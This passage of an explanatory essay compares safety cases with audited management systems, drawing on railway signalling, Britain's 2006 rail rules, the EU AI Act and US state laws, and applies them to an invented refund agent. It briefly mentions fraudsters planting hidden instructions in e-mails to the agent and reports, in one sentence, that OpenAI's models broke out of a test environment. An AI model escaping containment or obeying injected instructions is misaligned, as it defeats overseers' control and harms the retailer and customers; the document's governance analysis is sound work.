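The refund agent resembles a driverless truck more than most software agents do, because it has only one task. The retailer could turn the agent's existing limits into an operating domain by adding that it handles only e-mails in English about orders from the past 90 days. Everything else would go to a clerk, much as a truck pulls over when it reaches the edge of its domain. The retailer could also borrow the confirmatory test by having a reviewer send the agent a few e-mails that its engineers haven't seen and compare the results with the predictions in the safety case. Reporting would be easier than for vehicles in one respect, because the retailer already knows that the agent handles 100,000 cases a year.

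The operating domain gives the retailer less protection, however. A truck can measure rain, and its engineers know roughly how rain affects its cameras and brakes. Most other road users are also trying to avoid a collision. The retailer's agent can check the date of an order, but it can't reliably tell whether an e-mail comes from a fraudster, who will try to make it look ordinary. An e-mail in English about a recent order for $150 is inside the domain even if it contains hidden instructions.

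Simulation is weaker for the retailer too. A simulated truck obeys known laws of motion, and engineers can check the simulator against physical measurements. No comparable laws describe what customers will write, so the retailer has to rely on old e-mails and on what testers can imagine. Harm can also be harder to notice. A crash leaves damage and often a police report, but a customer who is wrongly refused may not even complain, so the retailer would have to review a sample of refusals to find cases that no reporting threshold would catch.

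The comparison with vehicles is much weaker for an agent that can browse the web, use a company's files and send messages. Its user might ask it to book a flight in the morning and reorganise the payroll records in the afternoon. Nobody could list the situations it will meet the way a manufacturer lists roads and weather, and stopping halfway through the payroll might do more damage than finishing. Its deployer could still limit which files it opens and require approval for some actions. A safety case could support firm claims about those limits, but only much weaker claims about how well the agent behaves within them.

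## How have railways combined the two?

The UN rules for driverless vehicles require a safety management system alongside a safety case. Railway signalling engineers put evidence about management inside the safety case, as EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling systems, has required for more than twenty years. In 2006 the British government stopped requiring safety cases from train operators and made their permission to run trains depend on their safety management systems instead.

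### Six parts of a signalling safety case

The newest edition of the standard, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026*, came out in May 2026. The 2018 edition remains available until 31 May 2029. A Japanese guide to the 2018 edition, *EN 50129:2018（IEC 62425:2007） セーフティケースについて*, shows the six parts of a safety case. The table applies them to an invented system that lowers the barriers at a level crossing when a train approaches.

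| Part | Contents | Example from the level crossing |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | The system's boundaries and functions | The train detector, the controller and the barriers, but not the trains |
| Quality management report | Evidence that a suitable quality system governed the project | Records that engineers reviewed each drawing and installed the approved software |
| Safety management report | Evidence that staff carried out the safety plan | The list of hazards, and proof that someone independent of the designers validated the system |
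| Technical safety report | Evidence that the design is safe, even when parts fail | An analysis showing that the barriers come down if the detector's cable breaks |
| Related safety cases | Arguments about equipment the system depends on | The manufacturer's safety case for the detector |
| Conclusion | Whether the system meets its safety requirements, and on what conditions | The crossing is acceptably safe for trains travelling at up to 100 km/h |

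Engineers need the two management reports because testing can't show that a signalling system is safe enough. At the standard's highest safety integrity level, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this for one crossing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Engineers can calculate how often electronic components wear out, but not the chance that a programmer typed in the wrong distance. They can only show that people worked in a way that makes such mistakes less likely, and that somebody else checked for them.

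A supplier's ISO 9001 certificate can help with the quality management report. EVS (2017), Estonia's standards body, describes the approach of a companion railway standard, EN 50126-2, as consistent with ISO 9001. But the certificate covers the supplier in general, so the report still has to show what happened on the specific project.

The management reports can't replace the technical one either. The 2003 edition, as published in Slovenia by SIST (2003), listed evidence of quality management, of safety management, and of functional and technical safety as separate conditions for acceptance. Suppose the crossing's designers held every review meeting and signed every form, but nobody asked what the barriers do when the detector's cable breaks. A reviewer with only the management reports would conclude that a careful team had built the crossing, but the barriers might still stay up in front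 of a train. With only the technical report, the reviewer might find an excellent design but couldn't tell whether the installers had followed it.

### One crossing, three safety cases

A railway may have hundreds of similar crossings, and repeating the safety argument for the same detector at each one would waste a lot of time. EN 50129 therefore allows separate safety cases for a generic product, which can go into many systems; a generic application, which is a design for a class of systems; and a specific application, which is a single installation.

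Suppose, with invented figures, that a manufacturer sells a detector that counts passing train wheels. In the safety case, the manufacturer claims that the detector misses a train less than once in 100 million hours, provided every wheel is at least 30 centimetres across.

A signalling company uses this detector in a standard design for rural crossings. In its own safety case, the company claims that the barriers will be down before any train reaches the road. It cites the manufacturer's case for the detector's reliability instead of proving it again. But it can't know what will run on a railway it has never seen, so it passes on the condition about wheels. It also adds the condition that the detector be far enough up the line for the fastest train to take at least 40 seconds to get from there to the road.

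A railway then installs the design at one village crossing, and the third safety case must cover both conditions. Trains there may travel at 100 km/h, so they cover about 1,110 metres in 40 seconds. The installers put the detector 1,200 metres from the road, which gives 43 seconds. All the trains have large enough wheels, but the maintenance trolleys do not, so the railway requires trolley crews to stop and guard the road before crossing it.

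The third safety case now depends on trolley crews knowing and following the rule, which is a matter for the railway's safety management system. Drawing on their experience of several large signalling projects, Weits and Stanghellini (2019) write in *Misuse of safety cases* that engineers put much effort into extracting such information from safety cases for the customer's management system.

Five years later, the railway raises the speed limit to 120 km/h. A train now covers the 1,200 metres in 36 seconds. The crossing itself hasn't changed, and the safety cases for the detector and the standard design are as sound as before, but the case for the village crossing no longer holds. The managers who wanted faster trains have probably never read it. Unless the railway's procedure for changing a speed limit includes a check of these conditions, nobody may notice the problem until a train approaches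 while a driver is on the crossing.

Ireland's railway regulator, CRR, accepts safety cases for generic products and applications as support, but only a case for the specific project can support an authorisation. It suggests that applicants consider writing the generic ones anyway, since standard building blocks reduce the amount of reassessment on later projects. An earlier checklist from CRR also required the project's safety case to come from work under a certified or authorised safety management system. The European standard applies the same distinction across borders. It aims to let one country's railways accept generic products and applications that another country has approved, but not single installations. (A model, an agent built on it and one company's deployment of that agent could have separate safety cases in much the same way.)

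### When the document takes over

Passing on a condition can also be a way to avoid fixing a fault. Weits and Stanghellini give a simplified example from practice, in which a signalling system contained a minor error in the calculation of approach distances. Its owners could have corrected the generic application, but chose instead to tell signallers to cancel a train's route by hand only if they knew that no train was approaching or that any approaching train had stopped. The restriction stayed in place for a long time, and signallers had to remember it because the design had not been corrected.

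Weits and Stanghellini blame the effort of reopening a safety case. Once an independent assessor has approved it, any change that isn't clearly insignificant requires another assessment, so project teams prefer to leave the system unchanged, even when it has known faults. Security fixes can be delayed for the same reason. Teams also tend to put off checks until the safety case is due and skip whatever the assessor doesn't ask for. The safety case was supposed to summarise the safety work, but in practice it determines how much of that work teams do and when.

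They propose that engineers continually update the hazard list, test results and software versions, and treat the safety case as a snapshot of those records. They quote a fellow engineer, Wim Coenraad, who thought a supplier with good processes should need no more than ten pages and two weeks to write one. This would make safety cases easier to revise. But Coenraad also suggested that the case need only collect the evidence of quality and safety management activities, which is enough only if those activities have also produced the technical argument. A reviewer of the village crossing, for example, would still need to see the calculation that gives 43 seconds.

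### Britain's change of 2006

Before 2006, a British train operator had to submit a safety case for its operations. Under *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, nobody may run a train on the main line after 30 September 2006 without a safety management system and a current safety certificate. The system must include procedures for investigating accidents and near misses, emergency plans, and recurring internal audits.

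The government gave its reasons in the Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016). An EU directive required a common approach to railway safety, partly to open the market to operators from other countries. The government also wanted a quicker, less bureaucratic process, with one set of regulations instead of three. It wanted inspectors to spend less time assessing documents and more time checking on site that operators were controlling their risks. Its reasons did not include a failure of safety cases to keep passengers safe.

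The change was also smaller than it sounds. The Department for Transport described the new requirement as similar to the old one but assessed in less detail, which suggests that much of an operator's safety case had already described how the operator was managed. Some operators found the old regime more prescriptive, perhaps because it required them to follow every detail of their own accepted documents.

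The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has up to four months to assess an operator's application for a certificate, which lasts for up to five years. ORR says one of its primary roles is to check that operators have an effective safety management system and have put it into practice. It can prohibit a dangerous practice, prosecute, or revoke the certificate, without which the operator can't run trains. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 can recommend withdrawing a certificate, but the client can stay in business without it.

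Britain also kept separate checks on new equipment. Main-line operators must apply a standard risk-assessment method to significant changes. Operators outside the main line, such as tramways, must have an independent competent person verify new or altered vehicles and infrastructure that could significantly increase risk. Safety cases for signalling have, if anything, become more established. IEC (2025), which publishes international electrical standards, added a clause on safety cases and another on independent safety assessment to its general railway standard.

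### Did the change make railways safer?

Nobody really knows whether safety management systems under the new rules have made railways safer. The consultancy GL Noble Denton surveyed the industry four times between 2007 and 2009. The Department for Transport reports that in the last survey, 60% of respondents thought such a system had made no difference to safety, 20% thought safety had improved, and 13% thought it had suffered. The survey had only 23 respondents, and the percentages fit about 15 answers to this question, so about three people saw an improvement and two saw a decline.

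The evidence that inspectors shifted from office work to inspection is not much better. In a 2015 survey, 56% of the regulator's inspection staff who responded said that the time spent on inspections after the award of a certificate had increased or stayed the same. The Department for Transport concluded that this objective "appears to have been met". But only an increase would indicate a shift towards inspection, and the published figure combines the two answers.

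About half of the operators who answered said that getting a certificate took less time than getting a safety case accepted, and 55% said it cost less. The government had predicted that a typical train operator would then spend at most about £8,400 a year, in 2016 prices, on maintaining its management system, but nineteen responses gave an average of about £249,000. The two figures measure different things, since the prediction probably covered only keeping the documents up to date, while some operators counted the cost of their safety departments. Still, the reported costs suggest that a management system may not be a cheap alternative to a safety case.

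Later reviews have been favourable but add little evidence about accidents. The Department for Transport's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* (2021) recommended keeping the regulations based on 32 survey responses, but acknowledged that having so few made firm conclusions difficult. According to ORR's *Impact of ROGS* (2026), a third review in 2025 found that the regulations were working well and asked ORR to explain how operators' existing duties apply to AI, in guidance due by the end of 2026.

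The accident record can't settle the question either because, as in the North Sea, too much else changed over the same years. On 19 June 2026 a passenger train passed a red signal near Elstow in Bedfordshire and hit a stationary one. Its driver died and more than 160 passengers were hurt (White, 2026, *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*). Investigators are still examining why the train passed the signal, and one collision doesn't show that the certificates failed.

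### Which objects suit an argument?

So the British change is weak evidence that an audited process is better than a safety case for a train operator. It is somewhat better evidence that the switch was workable, since the industry has used the audited process for twenty years and few of those surveyed want to return to safety cases. Comparing a train operator with a crossing gives stronger reasons to prefer an audited process for the operator.

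The village crossing has a clear boundary, a short list of functions, and a design that stays the same for years. Engineers can state exactly what would make its safety case false, such as a train that arrives in 36 seconds. Dangerous failures are too rare to learn from, so the railway needs good reasons to trust the crossing before the first train arrives. The argument is worth months of work because most of it will also apply to the next crossing.

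This kind of argument works much less well for a train company, because drivers join and leave, the timetable changes, and new contractors take over cleaning the trains. An argument detailed enough to be worth checking would soon be out of date, while a more general one would mostly describe the company's procedures. An inspector will learn more by visiting a depot and asking drivers how much rest they had than by reading a promise that they will be rested.

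British operators write safety cases even for offshore oil platforms, which are huge and complicated, so size is not what matters here. Each case covers one platform, with known equipment in a known place, rather than the oil company.

The railways also never used the operator's certificate to settle questions about equipment. By the same reasoning, the refund agent needs its own safety argument, while an audited process is better suited to the retailer's training, purchasing and complaint handling.

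## Which of the two do AI laws ask for?

The EU's AI Act requires something like both, but only for uses it classifies as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, must run a quality management system. It must also judge that each system's remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer to requiring a safety case. California and New York mostly require developers to publish their own procedures and follow them.

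### High-risk systems in the EU

The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, but not giving refunds. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by researchers linked to the European committee that drafts AI standards, lists a customer-service agent that processes refunds among common agents. It concludes that this agent mainly triggers data-protection law and the AI Act's transparency rules, but would become high-risk if it took part in credit or insurance decisions.

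Suppose the retailer has customers in the EU and builds a second agent to assess their creditworthiness and decide who may pay in instalments. This credit agent would be high-risk.

Article 9 of the Act would require the retailer to identify and reduce the risks that the credit agent poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The retailer would have to test the agent against thresholds it had set in advance. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define an acceptable level.

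Under Article 11, the retailer must write technical documentation before the agent goes into service and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the agent's design and limits, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the performance measures suit the system. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for testing, handling data, reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and assigning responsibility, among other things.

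These documents would contain most of the material for a safety case, but the retailer doesn't have to assemble it into an argument. Suppose the tests show that the credit agent wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants, and a manager records this risk as acceptable. The manager has made the judgement that Article 9 requires. A reviewer of a safety case would also expect to read why 2% is low enough and what would change the manager's mind.

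There may be no such reviewer. Under Article 43, providers check their own compliance for most of the listed uses, including credit scoring. The retailer would check that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examine its own technical documentation, and sign a declaration that the agent complies. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, the kind of organisation that audited PIP. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the approval procedure for the product. National authorities can inspect the credit agent later, but outsiders might not read its documents until after customers had complained.

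None of these high-risk rules binds the retailer yet. They were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days before that date. The regulation gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason companies were finding compliance harder than expected. The rules will now apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

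### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Providers can make their compliance easier to defend by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system conforming to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden is then on the authorities to disprove compliance.

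The presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that standards bodies could in theory adopt a text that was "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". By publishing the reference, the Commission formally recognises that the standard adequately covers what it asked for.

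Only one standard for high-risk AI has got that far, the quality-management standard EN 18286:2026, known in draft as prEN 18286. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It is meant to help them satisfy Article 17.

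ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management-system standard, and it too became a European standard in 2026. But it is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so certification to it does not give the presumption of conformity.

The Act and ISO/IEC 42001 also differ in substance. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and Article 9 concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, and the organisation decides which risks are acceptable. A retailer could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with risk criteria designed mainly to limit its own losses on bad loans. Its certificate would also not show that it had the procedure Article 17 requires for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The retailer could reuse many of its records, but it would have to show that they met the Act's requirements.

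EN 18286 doesn't cover everything either, because it is a harmonised standard for managing the organisation. A provider that follows it fully still has to show that its credit agent is accurate and secure. In October 2026 the EU had no harmonised standard for judging the system itself, as those for risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity were still in development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

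How much legal protection EN 18286 gives may also be open to dispute. In its request for the standards, the European Commission described the Article 40 presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, the one EN 18286 was written to support. The European Parliament's timeline describes the presumption more broadly, as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations".

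### The model report

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these obligations. Following it does not give providers the presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for such models.

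A provider that follows the Code writes a framework for managing the risks of its models, and a Safety and Security Model Report on each one. The provider sends each report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must justify in detail in the report why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

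For example, a developer that claims its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack might have to add that the claim would no longer hold if somebody found a much better way to run the model. Stating that condition in advance makes it harder to ignore later.

The model report compares with a safety case as follows.

| Element of a safety case | What the Code requires in a model report |
|---|---|
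| Claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Stated use and setting | A description of the model and its expected uses, but not a separate assessment of every deployment |
| Argument | A detailed justification, with no set structure |
| Evidence | Results of the risk assessment, including samples of what the model produced in tests |
| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions that would end the justification, but no systematic search for flaws in the argument |
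| Residual risk | An account of the safety margins and of how the provider decided to proceed |
| Independent review | Outside evaluation of the model in many cases, but no official approval before release |
| Upkeep | An update when something materially undermines the justification, and regular updates for the most capable models |

The report comes close to a safety case covering catastrophic harm, but it is weaker on review and on defeaters. A developer can list future events that would undermine its argument without asking anyone to look for existing flaws. The report also leaves out most ordinary harm, such as incorrect refunds.

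The Code also has requirements for the organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, which requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would recognise much of this, but under the Code, providers can't substitute good management for the justification.

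### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on companies that train the models requiring the most computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

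| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A framework for managing catastrophic risk | A similar framework |
| What it publishes | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Largely the same |
| Who reviews the framework | The developer, at least once a year | The developer, at least once a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
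| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

California requires the report on a new model to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But neither state requires a developer to use outside evaluators or to get official approval before releasing a model. Unlike the EU's Code, they also don't require a developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

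These laws are therefore closer to a management-system standard than to a safety case. The company describes its procedures and then has to follow them. But unlike a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it doesn't need an independent auditor to check that it does. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes, whistleblower reports, and investigations by the state.

### OpenAI's framework and the missing risk tiers

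OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code.

OpenAI's approach draws on both safety cases and management-system standards. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, but the only ISO certification it cites is ISO 27001, for information security. It also promises to document why each covered model's systemic risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may fail. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

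Some of the framework's rules would improve a safety case. OpenAI treats a model's test performance as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may find better ways to run it. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it. But OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts for their views. It also promises to write a justification, but the public may not see it and so may be unable to judge whether it is any good.

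In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the complaint concerns the risk tiers in OpenAI's framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It sets out three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July, or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

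OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and said that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project objected that the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. That gap is hard to overlook after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July.

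OpenAI's wording gives it some discretion, since it promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. Staff may also have assigned tiers without publishing them. But in the framework, OpenAI equates its model reports with the transparency reports that California requires developers to publish, so the Midas Project had good reason to expect the assessments there. The missing tiers are stronger evidence that OpenAI failed to publish assessments than that it failed to carry them out.

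If the allegation is correct, it shows that OpenAI didn't follow its own procedure, which is the kind of failure an auditor of a management system looks for. It doesn't show that Astra was too dangerous to release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that California lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. One drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A developer that had never mentioned tiers for loss of control would not have faced this complaint.

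### How the laws reach agents

The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent is legally an AI system like any other, and that its obligations depend on the field it works in, what it does, and whose rights it affects. If an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately. The supplier is responsible for the model. If the retailer builds the refund agent and uses it under its own name, it is responsible for the agent as both provider and deployer.

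The Act's main requirement for the refund agent is transparency, meaning that customers generally have to be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system. Cobalt (2026), a law firm, notes that the transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the delay to the high-risk rules. The two American laws don't apply to the retailer's agent, although they may apply to the company that trained its model.

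As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, and the European Commission's help desk described its views as "only preliminary". According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), later draft guidelines on high-risk classification address complex and interconnected systems. These may help a company whose agent passes work to other agents, one of which makes a high-risk decision.

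Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would be short for the refund agent, which reads e-mails, looks up orders, sends replies and pays refunds. The retailer could use the same inventory to define the scope of a safety case and look for hazards.

They also call for limits on an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the model, as the retailer's payment software already does. The draft European standard on risk management would require providers to consider a system's autonomy when identifying its risks. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions the level of automation only in its annexes.

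Changes in an agent's behaviour are harder to deal with. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that it had not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the credit agent keeps notes on past applicants and gradually becomes stricter with people in certain postcodes, although nobody has changed its model or instructions. If the retailer can't trace when or why the agent's behaviour changed, it can't tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with such untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements; an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not solve the problem.

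The retailer also depends on information it may not have. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the companies that make models, those that build systems from them, and those that use the systems. The AI Act requires model providers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. But a provider following the Code sends the full model report, with its justification for accepting the risk, to the AI Office. The retailer has no general right to read it, even though its own safety case is incomplete without the supplier's argument.

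## How could the two be combined for an AI agent?

Safety cases and management systems work best when a system stays the same long enough for somebody to examine it, but AI agents often change too quickly. A manager can give an agent a new tool in a minute, and a supplier can replace its model overnight. The agent may also take on tasks that nobody listed or hand part of its work to another agent.

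### Why agents strain both methods

Huang notes that changing any part of a deployment may change what the agent does. Suppose a manager lets the refund agent issue store credit as well as card refunds. The safety case assumes that the agent in service is the one the engineers tested, but they never tested store credit. The management system's change procedure works only if staff recognise a change as significant and report it, and the manager may have thought this one was only a settings update.

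When the supplier replaces the model, the old test results no longer apply. The retailer's purchasing and change procedures also become harder to apply, because nobody at the retailer made the change. UL Solutions, a large testing company, certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 under its *Service Terms* (2026), which require customers to report material changes, including changes of model, before deploying them. A retailer that learns of an update a week later can't do that, and under the same terms a customer that fails to give the required notice loses its certificate.

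Open-ended tasks cause a different problem. If the retailer told its agent to "settle complaints", the agent might promise a replacement, offer a discount, or admit to a fault that the company disputes. The safety case assumes that the engineers have listed the serious hazards and that their test e-mails resemble the real ones, and neither assumption would hold. A risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 would also be less reliable, because it starts from the system's intended use and "settle complaints" defines that use only vaguely.

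IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for companies that deploy agents, includes an example of conflicting agents that is close to the retailer's business. A customer-support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both follow their instructions, so the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. A safety case that covers only one agent would miss this conflict. Each agent probably has an owner under the management system, but nobody may be responsible for conflicts between agents.

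### Which claims can an audited process support?

The retailer could make the safety case the main document and use records from its management system as evidence for some of the claims, much as railway signalling engineers do. The mapping below was devised for the invented refund agent, as were the rules for certificates, the worked change, the monitoring thresholds and the table of disclosures that follow it. None of them comes from a standard or published scheme, and nobody has tried them.

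| Claim about the refund agent | What an audited process can contribute | What the claim still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reviews its permissions every quarter | Dated reviews, with the reviewer's name and any corrections | A comparison with the permissions in the live payment software |
| Incidents reach a responsible person | An incident procedure and records of past incidents | A planted error, timed until it reaches that person |
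| Changes trigger a reassessment | A change procedure and records of past reassessments | A search of the software's own logs for changes that nobody reported |
| The supplier gives notice before changing the model | A contract and a record of past notices | An automatic check of the model version |
| Unauthorised refunds occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases | Proof that the test records are genuine and concern the right version | The tests themselves, attacks by skilled testers, and the refund ledger |

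The first three claims are about what people in the company do, so records of what they did are direct evidence. Those records still need checking against the live software, because review minutes can be wrong or out of date.

An audited process can't support the figure of 1 in 10,000. Suppose two retailers follow identical procedures but buy their models from different suppliers. One retailer's agent pays an unauthorised refund in 1 case in 50,000, and the other's in 1 case in 500. Both retailers could pass the same audit, so a pass doesn't show which rate an agent has.

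The process does help protect the evidence. Thirty thousand clean tests are weak evidence if the testers used last year's model or somebody deleted the failures. Good records can rule out both defeaters, but they can't substitute for testing.

### When does a certificate count as evidence?

A certificate should count in the refund agent's safety case only if its scope covers this deployment, the auditors sampled the relevant process, and the records are current. If any condition fails, the retailer can still offer its own records, but a reviewer would have to examine them without relying on the auditor.

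The scope should be the easiest to check, because the certificate states it. A supplier's certificate covers the supplier's management system, not the retailer's. Even AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, takes this view in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission argues that a provider's certificates can inform a buyer's checks but don't by themselves show that the buyer has configured and controlled its own system properly.

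Finding out what the auditors sampled takes more work, because the retailer would have to look in the audit report or ask the auditors to include the refund agent next time. If the auditors examined how the incident procedure was applied to a different AI system, their finding is weaker evidence, because the refund team may not follow the procedure as carefully.

A certification result can also be out of date. UL Solutions states that a result applies only to the scope and point in time assessed. If the auditors visited in March and the retailer changed its model in June, the audit is some evidence that staff handle changes properly, but only a record from June can show that they handled this one properly.

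Even when all three conditions hold, the safety case should cite the particular finding, such as "auditors traced four incidents to the named owner", not just the certificate. UL Solutions guarantees nothing about a specific AI system, and its terms limit its liability to the fees and expenses the customer paid.

### Raising the refund limit to $2,000

The retailer now wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $2,000 without approval. Suppose 2,000 of its 100,000 cases a year involve refunds between $200 and $2,000, and a clerk has been approving those.

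Before anyone changes the payment software, the engineers revisit subclaim 1. The retailer accepted fewer than ten unauthorised refunds a year because they would cost less than $2,000 in total. At the new limit, nine could cost $18,000. The retailer decides to keep the old claim and add a stricter one, that at most one unauthorised refund a year exceeds $200, so eight small refunds and one large one would cost at most $3,600.

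The old tests can't support the new claim. In those tests, the agent passed every request above $200 to a clerk, so nobody has seen what it does when it can pay one itself. To show a failure rate of no more than one in the 2,000 large cases handled each year, the engineers need about 6,000 large test cases without a failure, by the rule of three. Waiting for that many real cases would take three years, so they have to replay old e-mails and write new ones. They should also repeat the hostile tests, even though the model is the same, because a fraudster who wouldn't spend a day trying to steal $200 might do so for $2,000.

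The other claims need different amounts of work:

- **Customers' data (subclaim 2):** The agent can open the same records as before, so the old tests still apply. The reviewer only has to confirm that nobody added a tool, for example one for viewing photographs of damaged goods.
- **Wrongful refusals (subclaim 3):** This reopens, because losing a $1,500 refund does a customer much more harm than losing $30. Senior staff compare the agent's decisions with the clerks' on a new sample of large claims.
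- **Detection and reversal (subclaim 4):** This reopens too. Managers plant errors of more than $200, including some at weekends, and may set a shorter deadline for finding them.
- **Completeness of the hazard list:** The clerk used to be a second pair of eyes. Without one, an employee who knows how the agent decides could claim refunds on expensive goods that he never sent back.

AIUC recommends this kind of targeted reassessment where a company can show which parts of the system a change doesn't affect. AIUC's list of changes that should trigger one includes transaction authority and approval thresholds. UL Solutions' long list doesn't include payment limits, so the retailer should ask whether it has to report this change. A company that relied on a certifier's list alone might raise the limit tenfold without telling anyone outside the company.

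The head of customer service can request the change but shouldn't approve it. A reviewer from outside the team challenges the revised case. The finance director then accepts the risk of fraud, and the manager who answers for complaints accepts the risk of wrongful refusals. The management system is most useful here, because its change procedure can require both signatures before an administrator raises the ceiling, and it leaves a record that an auditor can sample.

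The retailer should also raise the limit in steps, perhaps to $500 first. IMDA recommends gradual rollouts and describes one by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. GovTech first gave AI coding assistants to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It prepared further controls while it watched what happened.

Finally, the payment software stops the agent after ten refunds above $200 in a day and sends the rest to a clerk. If 500 people copied one successful e-mail, they could take $1 million without this cap, but at most $20,000 on the first day in refunds above $200 with it. The loss on the following days depends on how soon somebody notices.

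### Monitoring that can force a halt

Most safety cases describe a system as it was at approval. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carlan et al., 2024) proposes using software to link each claim to its evidence and to measurements from the system in use. If a measurement crosses a threshold or evidence goes out of date, the software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide how to revise the argument.

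The measurements are safety performance indicators like those in UL 4600, and Carlan and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on driverless vehicles. An ordinary business measure, such as the average time to answer a customer, can get worse without making any safety claim false. A safety performance indicator has a threshold at which people should stop relying on the claim it tests. The refund agent might have these:

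| Indicator | Claim it tests | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds above $200 | At most one a year | A second within 12 months | The $200 limit returns |
| Unauthorised refunds of any size | Fewer than ten a year | Four in a month | A clerk approves every refund |
| Wrongful refusals in a monthly sample | No more than the clerks made | Above the clerks' rate two months running | A clerk reviews every refusal |
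| Time taken to find planted errors | Staff find errors before the deadline | Two missed deadlines in a row | The $200 limit returns |
| Model version | The tests concern the model in service | Any unexpected version | All payments stop until the engineers repeat the tests |
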